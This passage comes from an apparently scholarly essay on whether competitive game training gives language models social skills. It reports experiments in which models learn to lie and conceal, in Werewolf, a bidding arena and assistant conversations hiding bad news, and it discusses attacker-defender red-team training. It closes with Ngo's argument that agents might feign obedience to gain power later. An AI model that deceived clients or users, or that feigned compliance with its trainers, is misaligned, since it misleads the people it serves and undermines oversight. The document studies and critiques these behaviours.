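Later projects tried to increase this transfer. MARSHAL, which Yuan and colleagues presented in 2026, trains a model by self-play in both cooperative and competitive games. He, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* that MARSHAL also improved play in games outside its training. This is transfer to other games, but it is not by itself a sign of escalation.

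Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, were concerned that a reward for winning strengthens whatever reasoning came before a win, including tricks that are useless elsewhere. A model might learn that a king beats a queen in Kuhn poker, when the more useful lesson is to list the possible cases and compare their expected values. They therefore had GPT-4 judge the reasoning in each game and changed the training signal to

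$$A' = A\,\varphi + 0.2\,\psi.$$

$\varphi$ ranges from 0, for reasoning tied to the game, to 1, for reasoning that would work anywhere. $\psi$ ranges from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts over the game. Suppose a win has $A=0.6$. With $\varphi=1$ and $\psi=1$ it counts as 0.8, but with $\varphi=0$ and $\psi=-1$ it counts as −0.2, so training discourages the reasoning even though it led to a win.

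The trained model solved 60 percent of the problems in AMC-23, a set from a mathematics competition, compared with 50 percent for the untrained model. When Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL's own code, the resulting model scored 45 percent, lower than the untrained model. Liu and colleagues had reported that SPIRAL raised the score on the same test from 42.4 to 61.6 percent. The two groups' scores for the same untrained model differ by almost 8 points, so any single result on this test is weak evidence.

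The new model also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash more often than the SPIRAL model did in three unfamiliar games, including one about telling truth from deception, but with only ten matches per game. This is again improvement rather than escalation, and competition was not its only cause, because GPT-4's judgements also contributed.

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed the shortage of games by having a language model write new two-player zero-sum games within fixed templates. A second model programmed each game independently from its description, and the researchers rejected any game on which the two programs disagreed. Together with the three SPIRAL games, this gave 29 game families and 336 variants.

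Training had two stages. A small model first imitated games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself, and then trained by self-play. For comparison, Li and colleagues had other copies imitate the larger model's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems. The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning tests:

| Model | Untrained | After imitating ordinary reasoning | After imitating game play | After game play and self-play |
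|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 53.7% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitating a larger model added 17.0 points and self-play added 2.4. Ordinary reasoning problems worked almost as well as games, and for Mistral-Nemo they worked better. When Li and colleagues removed the larger model's reasoning and kept only its moves, Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell to 28.8 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from copying a stronger model's written reasoning rather than from self-play.

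With the same number of recorded games, going from 4 families of games to 23 raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 59.1 to 63.5 percent. Hide-and-seek similarly went through more phases in a more varied world. The scores show transfer from games to other reasoning, but they don't measure whether the players kept finding counter-strategies.

*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a training procedure that accounts for the opponent's learning. One of its games is a version of Taboo in which an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word, while the defender tries to work out what the word is. An ordinary update makes changes that would have helped against the opponent as it was. The paper's update adds a term that estimates how a change by one player would alter what the other learns next, and how that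 would affect the first player in turn. Wang and colleagues report that the resulting models also did better than conventionally trained ones in other strategic games. This design is closer to an arms race because each update anticipates a counter-adaptation, but better scores in other games are evidence of improvement, not escalation.

### Training in social deduction games

Social deduction games, unlike two-player games, give a model allies to persuade and a group to hide in. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on a simplified version of Among Us. Crewmates move between rooms and complete tasks while a hidden imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, the survivors each speak twice, then vote on whom to eject. Players see what happens in their own room, so they can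 support accusations with evidence.

As in Capture the Flag, the final result alone gives a model little to learn from, so Sarkar and colleagues added two rewards for crewmates:

1. For listening, the model had to predict the imposter's identity after each message, and training improved these predictions.
2. For speaking, a message earned more if it made the other crewmates more confident about who the real imposter was.

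The crewmates learned to accuse suspects directly and give evidence. They won about twice as often as crewmates trained by standard reinforcement learning, and more than three times as often as untrained models over four times their size. They also still performed well against imposters that adapted to them.

Both extra rewards used the imposter's true identity, and no animal gets such help. The rewards favoured only detection and truthful persuasion, so Sarkar and colleagues' results show one side improving, not an escalation between liars and detectors. The gains they report are in Among Us itself.

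Zhang, Zhai and colleagues compared different rewards in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (October 2026). They first trained a model in six games, rewarding it only for winning. The model controlled one player, and fixed pretrained models controlled the others. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the win rate reached about 88 percent at one point but ended near 38 percent. In Avalon, where a good team has to complete missions despite hidden traitors, it rose from about 23 to 39 percent.

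The Assassin in Avalon was an exception. This member of the evil team can still win at the end by identifying Merlin, a player on the good team. When rewarded only for winning, the Assassin improved steadily while its messages became shorter. It seems to have learned to say little until the final guess, which decides much of its reward.

Rewarding particular skills worked more reliably. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for correctly guessing hidden roles, its accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 percent in Avalon and from 46 to 65 percent in Werewolf. The gain in Werewolf was much larger after three days of discussion than after one, so the model had apparently become better at using accumulated evidence.

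Zhang and colleagues also trained models to deceive in One Night Werewolf, where the Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf survives. They rewarded the Minion for getting other players to vote for an innocent player of its choice. Across five models, that player's share of the votes rose by 2.1 to 28.7 percentage points. Detection and deception therefore both improved when rewarded directly, but in separate experiments, so the improved detectors never faced deceivers that had learned from them.

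Persuasiveness did not help a model that suspected the wrong players. In a test with no training, Qwen3-4B won 21 percent of its Werewolf games on the good side. Instructions to track hidden roles raised this to 30 percent, while instructions to influence other players lowered it to 12 percent. With both sets of instructions, it won 34 percent.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the whole good side with rewards for identifying roles and influencing votes. In nine-player Werewolf, its win rate rose from about 10 percent to at least 95 percent. It played 100 games against each of nine different wolf models and won between 72 and 96 percent of them, so it had learned more than the weaknesses of one opponent. The wolves did not learn, so the good side improved without escalation between the two sides. The tests did not include games other than Werewolf.

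Evaluators who did not know which model had played also rated the trained model's play higher, at an average of 2.52 out of 5 compared with 1.43 for the untrained model. Its play seemed only slightly more human-like. Zhang and colleagues describe the evaluators as invited people but also check for overlap between the evaluator and a Qwen model that played the wolves, so a model may have supplied some of the ratings.

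In November 2026, He and colleagues got better results by rewarding only wins and penalizing unreadable moves. They trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolves, Undercover and Insider, and held out Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon for testing. The model first learned to imitate turns from 292 games that stronger models had won. During reinforcement learning, it controlled one player, fixed copies of an earlier version played its teammates, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the opposing team.

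For each update they played 36 different deals, eight times each. The training procedure compared each result with the average for the same deal, which removed much of the luck of getting an easy role. If the model won six of the eight games, each win counted as about 0.58 and each loss as −1.73. If it won all eight, that deal contributed nothing to the update. This comparison and the imitation stage may explain why a reward for winning worked better here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

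Against Gemma, the win rate in the three training games rose from 33.3 percent to 56.7 percent after imitation and 81.1 percent after reinforcement learning. In the three test games, it rose from 38.6 percent to 39.7 percent and then 54.4 percent. He and colleagues chose the version that did best in the test games, so the transfer was less dependable than it appears from these figures. When they repeated the training, the win rate in the test games reached 51.4 percent early on but had fallen to 38.1 percent by the same point in training as the chosen version. Ten shorter runs averaged 45.8 percent.

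They also compared the two sides, using Qwen3.8-27B as an opponent that the model had not met in training. The win rates below cover all six games:

| Side the model played | Opponent | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority | Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden players | Gemma-3-27B | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden players | Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% |

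Almost all of the majority's gains carried over to the new opponent, but none of the hidden players' gains did. Majority players learned to share private information, call for votes against named suspects and vote together, which should help against most opponents. Hidden players seem to have learned what Gemma would believe. Like Rice's male fruit flies, they improved against a fixed target, but the hidden players' improvement disappeared against a different one.

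Hidden players accused someone they knew to be innocent in 34 percent of their speeches, up from 22 percent, while the share containing a statement they knew to be false fell from 13 to 8 percent. An accusation is harder to disprove than a false claim about what happened. Many hidden players also blended in by copying what their opponents had said, though this mostly stopped later in training.

The model changed in a similar way outside the games. He and colleagues gave it conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. Outright falsehoods fell from 47 percent of conversations after imitation training to 31 percent after the longest training in the games, while concealment and evasion rose from 27 to 45 percent. Training in the games thus made the model's dishonesty harder to catch, but the share of truthful answers hardly changed.

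Longer training also made the model play worse. After 240 updates instead of 180, it won more of the training games but only 44.7 percent of the test games. Its speeches became formulaic and, in Chameleon, sometimes nonsensical.

Gemma was not trained during the main experiment, so that experiment can't show escalation. He and colleagues also tried self-play, with one model controlling both teams. At first this worked as well as the main method. After 40 updates, the self-play model won 68.6 percent of training games against Gemma, although it had never trained against it. Near the 90th update the model collapsed and began to produce endless text, even when they restarted the run. Self-play may be harder in social deduction games than in backgammon because a model can also go wrong in how it talks, but one failed set-up doesn't show that self-play can't work in these games.

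Developers can also use this kind of rivalry to make models safer. In Self-RedTeam (2025), an attacker learns to write requests that draw harmful answers out of a language model, while a defender learns to resist them. The two train together in a deliberate arms race, so each new attack can lead to a new defence. To show escalation, later defenders would also have to resist all the earlier attacks. The practical benefit depends on whether they resist attacks from outside the training, which KataGo's defenders often failed to do.

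### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

A language model can also adapt to competition without changes to its weights. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a bidding arena in which two agents compete for a client's contract. Each agent has a private profile that lists its true abilities, costs and deadlines, and the client sees only what the agents say. The 50 scenarios range from technology consulting to retail. One copy of GPT-4o plays the client, and another compares the agents' statements with their profiles to count the lies.

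An agent starts with written instructions and changes them in three steps:

1. It takes part in a bidding session and sees its own statements, its rival's statements and the results.
2. It writes down what it thinks it should learn from the session.
3. It rewrites its instructions accordingly and uses them in later bids.

Agents in the neutral condition could draw any lesson. Those in the honesty-guided condition had to favour truthful and open strategies, and those in the deception-guided condition had to look for ways to mislead. Ying and colleagues allowed only one revision. The language model itself did not change, as in the Core War experiment.

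The following results are for agents whose instructions did not say whether they could deceive:

| Model | Bids won, before and after | Sessions with a lie, before and after | Turns with a lie, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6%, 48% | 94%, 98% | 64%, 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4%, 36% | 90%, 96% | 54%, 70% |
| Grok 4 | 10%, 40% | 86%, 90% | 36%, 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8%, 44% | 88%, 94% | 52%, 68% |
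| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4%, 20% | 84%, 92% | 40%, 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2%, 32% | 88%, 92% | 44%, 56% |

Ying and colleagues describe this as a drift towards deception. All six models lied more often after the revision, but they had already lied in at least 84 percent of sessions, so competition in the arena strengthened an existing tendency.

It is also unclear how much the extra lies helped. Before any revision, when Ying and colleagues told GPT-5 that it could deceive, it lied in 78 percent of its turns and won 8 percent of bids. After a revision without that permission, it lied in the same share of turns but won 48 percent of bids. The difference must have come from something other than how often it lied. The lies may have become more convincing, or the bids may have improved in other ways.

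Agents given the honesty guidance could win too. Gemini won every bid under it while lying in only about 40 percent of turns. Gemini and Kimi made more than five separate false claims per session in this condition, compared with fewer than four in the neutral one. Ying and colleagues interpret this as a sign that honesty takes more rhetorical effort. But they define this number as a count of deceptive claims, so these agents were hardly honest, and the condition is a poor test of whether honest agents can compete.

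Ying and colleagues tested whether the strategies carried over by taking instructions written after one scenario and using them in nine others. With deception-guided instructions, Gemini and Qwen won every time. With honesty-guided instructions, Qwen won 67 percent, equivalent to six of the nine. Deceptive strategies therefore transferred to other bidding contests, and for Qwen they transferred better than supposedly honest ones. This transfer is narrower than the change He and colleagues found in ordinary conversations.

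Ying and colleagues also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. Their experiment doesn't test this. It shows an agent improving through a single revision after one contest, which leaves no time for rivals or clients to develop counter-strategies. The client never finds out that it hired a bidder who lied, so it can't become more suspicious. In McNally and Jackson's model, cooperators kept deception in check by getting better at spotting deceivers.

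The agents mostly acknowledged their deception in their notes. In the neutral condition, Gemini explicitly chose deception in its written reflections in 80 percent of turns. When the agents assessed their own statements, they identified every lie that the auditor had found. But under deception guidance, Gemini and Qwen missed about 30 percent of their lies, often describing them as legitimate tactics. Ying and colleagues call this self-deception. A simpler explanation is that instructions to mislead the client also affected how the agents described their own conduct.

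## Whether competitive training supplies the history that pretraining lacks

Competitive training might give a language model the interactive history that pretraining does not. But a monkey's history has several parts, and a training method can supply some without others.

### The parts of an interactive history

At least six parts seem to matter for learning to deal with rivals:

1. **Consequences for one's own acts.** What the learner does affects what happens to it, and this changes how it acts later. Scrub-jays that had stolen food protected their own, while those that had only watched rarely did.
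2. **Opponents that adapt.** A trick that works now may fail later because its victims have learned from it.
3. **Repeated dealings with known individuals.** The learner meets the same individuals again and can tell them apart.
4. **Mixed motives.** The others are partly allies and partly rivals, so the learner has to decide whom to help and when.
5. **A cost to being caught.** A deceiver loses something, such as future help, when others detect the deception.
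6. **Inheritance combined with lifetime learning.** An animal inherits drives and abilities that evolved over many generations, then learns about its own companions.

Pretraining supplies none of the first five directly. It comes closest to the inheritance in the sixth, because text passes on what other people learned from their dealings. The three kinds of competitive training typically supply the following:

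| Part | Two-player self-play | Population training | Language-model training in games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences for one's own acts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opponents that adapt | Yes, but they are copies | Yes | Seldom, since most opponents are fixed models |
| Repeated dealings with known individuals | No | Seldom, since partners usually change | Only within one game |
| Mixed motives | No, if the game is zero-sum | In some games | In some games, such as Diplomacy |
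| A cost to being caught | Only through lost games | Mostly through lost games | Within one game, for example by a vote |
| Inheritance and lifetime learning | Weights last, but most agents learn little during a game | In some designs | Pretrained weights, plus what the model picks up during a game |

Two-player self-play fully supplies the first part of this history and, with a reservation, the second. That was enough to produce bluffing in poker and Stratego, but not enough for Diplomacy, where DORA played badly with anyone except copies of itself. The missing parts therefore seem to matter most when an agent needs allies.

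### The argument for learning from other agents

Leibo and colleagues start from what they call the "problem problem". An agent becomes only as clever as its tasks require, and researchers can't invent harder tasks fast enough. Other learning agents create new tasks without anyone designing them.

Leibo and colleagues, however, doubt that competition is sufficient. Rivals may keep setting one another the same few challenges, and other animals have had rivals for as long as our ancestors did without developing anything like human technology. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to humans' exceptionally long cultural memory. People keep old solutions and build on them, whereas another species might lose them and have to start again.

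This explanation suggests a larger role for pretraining than Leibo and colleagues discussed in 2019. Written text holds much of human cultural memory, so a language model begins with strategies that people accumulated over centuries. AlphaStar similarly needed records of human games because it was very unlikely to find complicated strategies by chance. On this view, competitive training mainly gives a language model practice in using strategies it already encountered in pretraining.

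Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues focus more on what text can't contain, arguing that the bottleneck in AI is moving from absorbing data to generating new data. An algorithm that had learned everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. Reinforcement learning does generate new data, but a lone agent in a small, unchanging world soon repeats the same actions and stops learning. Training a language model naively on its own output also works badly, because the rarer parts of the data disappear. But when several agents learn together, each one's progress changes what the others experience.

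They expect social relationships to be an especially good source of new problems. Lasting relationships allow individuals to return favours, which lets some gain by cheating. Others then benefit from detecting cheats, and cheats benefit from being less obvious. But they say existing multi-agent algorithms still fail to keep building one innovation on another.

Their case for interaction therefore gives only limited support to self-play as researchers have mostly used it. They think arms races in two-player zero-sum games eventually stop producing new experience, and that continuing innovation seems possible only outside such games. They also distinguish between groups in which individuals interact anonymously and groups in which it matters who is who. Go and poker programs trained through anonymous interaction, but the sequence from favours to cheating to detecting cheats needs a group in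 which identity matters.

### Sutskever's narrower claim

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more hopeful about self-play in a 2017 talk. He suggested that our ancestors' intelligence grew quickly because their standing in the tribe depended on competing with other clever individuals, and that competition between artificial agents might similarly produce social skills, language and an understanding of other minds. He joked that at least one scientific paper supported the claim about our ancestors.

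By November 2025 Sutskever was more cautious. In Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he says self-play had interested him because it could create models using computing power but no data. He calls it "too narrow" and says it is good only for "negotiation, conflict, certain social skills, strategizing". He thinks the idea is now used in related methods, such as debate between models or rewarding one model for finding mistakes in another's work.

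This is a good objection to self-play as a route to general intelligence, but it hardly applies to the idea that competition teaches a model to deal with rivals, because he exempts the skills involved. He was giving an opinion in an interview, though, and cited no experiment that measured those skills.

He and colleagues' results suggest that the benefits of training in games may be narrow even within Sutskever's list. They trained models on three hidden-role games, then tested them on 17 competitive social games. Reinforcement learning raised the overall ratings of models with 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters by 80, 42 and 39 Elo points, respectively. The gains came from hidden-role games and, for the smallest and largest models, from bargaining. Ratings in the bluffing games did not change significantly, so practice at hiding a role apparently did little for bluffing in general. However,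 the models had trained against a single fixed opponent, and varied opponents might have taught them more.

### Opponents that are copies

In self-play, the opponent has the same weights as the agent and therefore the same blind spots. KataGo, for example, misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. Two monkeys in a troop share most of their genes, but each has its own brain and its own experience.

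Using different language models as opponents may help less than one would expect. Sutskever says that pretrained models are all very similar because they learn from the same data, and that differences begin to appear only in later training. He also expects diminishing returns from working with copies of himself, because people who think differently would be more useful.

Designers can give each agent its own network, but this may not be enough either. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents with separate networks to play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Half of an agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against simple players that never learned. Each simple player had five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results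 of the previous round. Agents had to work out from their opponent's moves what kind of player they faced.

These agents learned to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple players and trained agents only against another learner, the agents ended up defecting. Variety among the opponents evidently mattered, and giving the learners separate weights did not provide it.

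Weis and colleagues then trained agents in stages to find out why variety led to cooperation:

1. An agent that trained against the simple players learned to recognise an opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply.
2. They stopped this agent's weights from changing and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by playing so that the adaptive agent cooperated while the new agent took the larger share of the points.
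3. They trained two extortionists against each other. Each one's attempts at extortion pushed the other towards cooperating, first within games and then, through the weight updates, in later games as well.

This is a reasonable answer to the objection about copies, at least for a game with only two moves. The design also supplies part of the sixth item on the list. An agent adapts to one opponent during a game without changing its weights, while the weights change slowly over many games. The two processes roughly correspond to what an animal learns in its lifetime and what it inherits.

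### Rewards that designers choose

Animals don't choose the drives that evolution gives them, so the fact that designers choose a program's reward doesn't show that the program has nothing of its own at stake. A reward for winning also leaves the tactics open, so DeepNash could learn to bluff without anyone rewarding bluffs.

The difference matters more for cooperation. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that mammals start with biology that helps them get along. The hormone oxytocin, which surges during birth and nursing, supports the bond between mother and young, and friendships and coalitions seem to build on the same system. An agent rewarded only for its own points has no such system to build on.

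*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a game called Clean Up. Five players pick apples in an orchard. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, and eventually stop growing. A player can clean the river, but can't pick apples at the same time. Everyone benefits when somebody cleans, but each player would rather leave it to someone else. Most learning algorithms fail to produce cooperation in this game.

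Hughes and colleagues therefore gave their agents an extra reward that represented a wish for a good reputation. An agent lost reward if it had cleaned less than the others. It lost a smaller amount if it had cleaned more, because the others were then taking advantage of it. With this extra reward, agents with separate networks learned to clean the river and took turns at it as human players did.

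Designers could instead let such motives evolve, as Jaderberg and colleagues did with the internal rewards of their Capture the Flag agents. Hughes and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which evolution adjusted the agents' motives in Clean Up. Altruistic motives didn't evolve when an agent's fitness depended only on its own rewards, but they could evolve when group members' fitness was linked. Evolution can therefore replace hand-chosen motives, although designers still decide what counts as fitness.

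Pretraining might also supply something like social motives, because people write so much about what they want from one another. In Patel's interview, Sutskever compares emotions to a built-in estimate of whether things are going well. He says a model could perhaps get such an estimate from text, but that this isn't obvious.

### Weight updates and natural selection

Natural selection works on many individuals and training usually adjusts the weights of one network, but in simple cases the mathematics is the same. The equation behind DeepNash's training came from biology, where it describes how a strategy's share of a population grows if the strategy does better than average. In 1997 Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved that a simple form of trial-and-error learning also follows this equation as its steps become very small, with the share becoming the probability that one learner chooses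 the strategy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) builds on this result to treat evolutionary dynamics as the limit of standard learning rules. It also pairs a version of the equation that includes mutation with a training method that rewards an agent for staying somewhat random.

The standard update for training a neural network departs from this equation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, 2019) showed that this update can do badly when conditions change even slightly. The network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The standard update changes an action's score in proportion to how often the agent takes that action, so the score of a rare action hardly changes.

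We can work out the effect for an agent with two tactics. Let $p$ be the probability of the rarer tactic, and suppose it now earns $d$ more than the other. With the same step size, $p$ grows at these rates:

$$\text{selection: } p(1-p)\,d \qquad\qquad \text{standard update: } 2p^2(1-p)^2\,d$$

If $p = 0.01$, selection increases it by $0.0099d$ per unit of time, while the standard update increases it by only about $0.0002d$. An old trick that becomes useful again because rivals have forgotten the defence would therefore return about fifty times more slowly at first under the standard update. Hennes's method changes one line of the update to remove the extra dependence on how common the action is. DeepNash's training used this method.

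Updates and selection therefore differ less than they seem to, at least in how existing strategies spread or die out. The equation does not explain where new strategies come from. In evolution, mutations are tested in many individuals at once, whereas a network explores by sometimes acting at random, and an update made for one situation can change what it does in others. Leibo and colleagues likewise write that researchers know much less about how new behaviour originates than about how it improves.

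### Reputation from one game to the next

In most self-play, each game starts afresh. An agent that bluffs too much does worse because its opponents learn to call more often, but no individual opponent remembers being fooled and refuses to deal with it again.

Agents can learn to keep track of one another's conduct if a game rewards it. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) describes agents trained on a modified prisoner's dilemma. In each training game, the agents shared random amounts of their rewards, and each had a varying degree of uncertainty about who was sharing with whom. An agent therefore had to judge from the others' behaviour whether they were friends. Baker then tested the agents in the ordinary game, where nobody shares rewards. Agents trained without the modification always defected. Those trained with it cooperated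 with each other and defected much more against a player that always defected.

Baker also trained groups of three, in which two agents played at a time while the third could watch. In one test, an agent watched until the last round and then met a player it had never faced. It defected much more often if that player had always defected against others than if it had always cooperated. The agent was responding to reputation, although nobody had given it a rule for doing so. In a harder test, an agent that had built some rapport with one partner had to choose how to treat that partner and a constant defector. It cooperated more with its partner, but far from perfectly. The results improved when training included more games against older versions of the agents.

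Hughes and colleagues compared this kind of behaviour with people's. Human groups in Clean Up kept the river clean when players could identify one another, but failed to when everyone was anonymous. The trained agents did the same. The reputation reward was therefore useful only when agents could connect past conduct with an individual.

Weis and colleagues' agents stopped cooperating when they received information about their opponents' identity, which seems to contradict this. But these agents knew from the start what strategy a simple player would use, or that the opponent was another learner. They no longer needed to learn from their opponent's behaviour during the game, so they did not become open to the mutual pressure that had led to cooperation. In Clean Up, by contrast, players could use identity only to keep track of what each of them had done.

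These experiments are thus good evidence that trained agents can learn about reputation within one game, which here lasted minutes or a few dozen rounds. A monkey, by contrast, may live with the same companions for years. A designer could give agents lasting names and memories, but these results don't show what agents would learn from them.

In Ying and colleagues' bidding arena, lying also carried no reputational penalty, because clients never found out about it. Yet permission to deceive did not make agents more successful. In contests with several turns, the stronger models that did not write out long reasoning won 80 percent of bids without any instruction about deception. With permission, they lied more and won 66 percent. Excessive lying may therefore be unprofitable even where nobody punishes it.

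### Strategy without written reasoning

If competitive training supplies some of this history, it might also teach a network to mislead others without first putting a plan into words. The clearest evidence that this can happen comes from Stratego, where DeepNash bluffed without search and the Barrage version of Ataraxos beat former world champions with one forward pass per move.

Chess networks show that a single pass can include some planning. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examines a network from Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by self-play. The network receives only the current position, but its internal activity contains information about future moves that affects its choice. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it can process information about positions up to seven moves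 ahead and consider more than one line of play, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position. This is evidence that a network can plan without writing out its steps, but it isn't evidence that a network can deceive that way, since chess players hide nothing on the board.

Language models also encode information about their opponents that they don't state, but they use it poorly. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested three models on repeated two-choice games, the hidden-role game Chameleon, and a larger version of Kuhn poker. In the two-choice games, the model received the history of play and had to reply with only the letter of its next action. The researchers trained simple formulas to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or card, from the model's internal activity just before it answered. They also asked the model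 about these facts directly.

In four of five comparisons, the beliefs that researchers decoded from the model's internal activity were more accurate than the model's own answers. But the model often did not act on these beliefs, and in about 95 percent of games it would have done better by choosing the best action for them. Models that had only been pretrained behaved similarly, so at least some of this ability to make inferences about opponents seems to come from pretraining on text.

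These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and the formulas may pick up information that a model has no way of using. Still, the result suggests that pretraining may teach a network to recognise what an opponent is likely to do, and that rewards for winning could then strengthen the connection between that recognition and a good move. Sobotka and colleagues did not train their models in games, so they didn't test this.

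A direct test would begin with two copies of the same pretrained model. One would train against opponents that adapt, while the other would imitate records of those games. Both would then play new opponents without writing out any reasoning. If only the first copy misled its opponents, and did so only when they lacked the information to detect the deception, it would have learned something from competition that the second copy did not learn from the records.

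Without such a test, we can't infer from Stratego that language models have learned to deceive in this way. DeepNash trained on billions of games, and its network could only play Stratego. He et al. found that a language model concealed more in ordinary conversations after training in games, but this change in what it wrote doesn't show that it had formed a plan without writing one. Even a model that could bluff without written reasoning would need a further reason to bluff the people training it.

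### From deceiving rivals to deceiving trainers

Some writers on AI safety worry about scheming, in which a model pretends to share its trainers' aims in order to gain power or avoid changes to its own aims. They have suggested that competitive training could give a model a reason to do this. In January 2021 Richard Ngo argued in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* that training many agents together is one of the most likely ways to build a generally intelligent system, and one of the most dangerous. Competition probably contributed to deception, manipulation and the desire for power in humans, so it might produce them in machines too. Ngo thought that systems trained only to answer questions or do other limited tasks might be safer.

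One commenter replied that honesty, too, had arisen from life in groups. Another objected that honesty evolved under particular conditions, such as when helpful behaviour benefits relatives who carry the same genes, and that nothing similar links an AI system to the humans it deals with. The social dilemma experiments partly support both points. Baker's agents learned to return cooperation, but only after Baker changed the rewards in training.

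Ngo describes how a dangerous motive might survive later training in *Multi-agent safety*. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Agents compete for a long time in a rich simulated world, for example over food.
2. Gathering resources and building coalitions help in almost every situation, so the agents come to want these things for their own sake.
3. Developers then give an agent a short period of training for a real job, such as running a company.
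4. The agent could give up its wish for resources. Or it could realise that obeying for now is the best way to get more of them later.

Ngo thinks the second outcome in step 4 is more likely, because it requires only one further inference from the agent, whereas the first requires removing a motive that training has long strengthened. The two outcomes would look the same to the developers until the agent had enough power to stop obeying.

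As a precaution, Ngo suggested that humans give agents instructions throughout the long first stage, often ones that conflict with what the agents already want. A commenter replied that this could fail in the same way, since an agent might learn to obey only because obedience helps it survive and gain resources. Ngo accepted the concern but hoped that starting early, before other motives were established, would make a large difference.

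The argument is plausible but rests mainly on a comparison with human evolution. Step 2 is its weakest point, because a habit that wins games need not become a general desire that the agent brings to other tasks. For example, the hide-and-seek agents had learned to build forts, but this gave them no head start when they had to build a shelter around another object.

Language models also train in nearly the opposite order from the agents Ngo describes. They first go through long pretraining on text, and competition comes later and is usually brief. In the study by He and colleagues, the longest training run used about 69,000 games, compared with 458 million for all six phases of hide-and-seek. Those 69,000 games changed how a model conceals things, but they give much less reason to expect a deeply rooted motive than the long competition Ngo describes would. Ngo's argument would apply more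 directly if developers made competition between agents the largest part of training.
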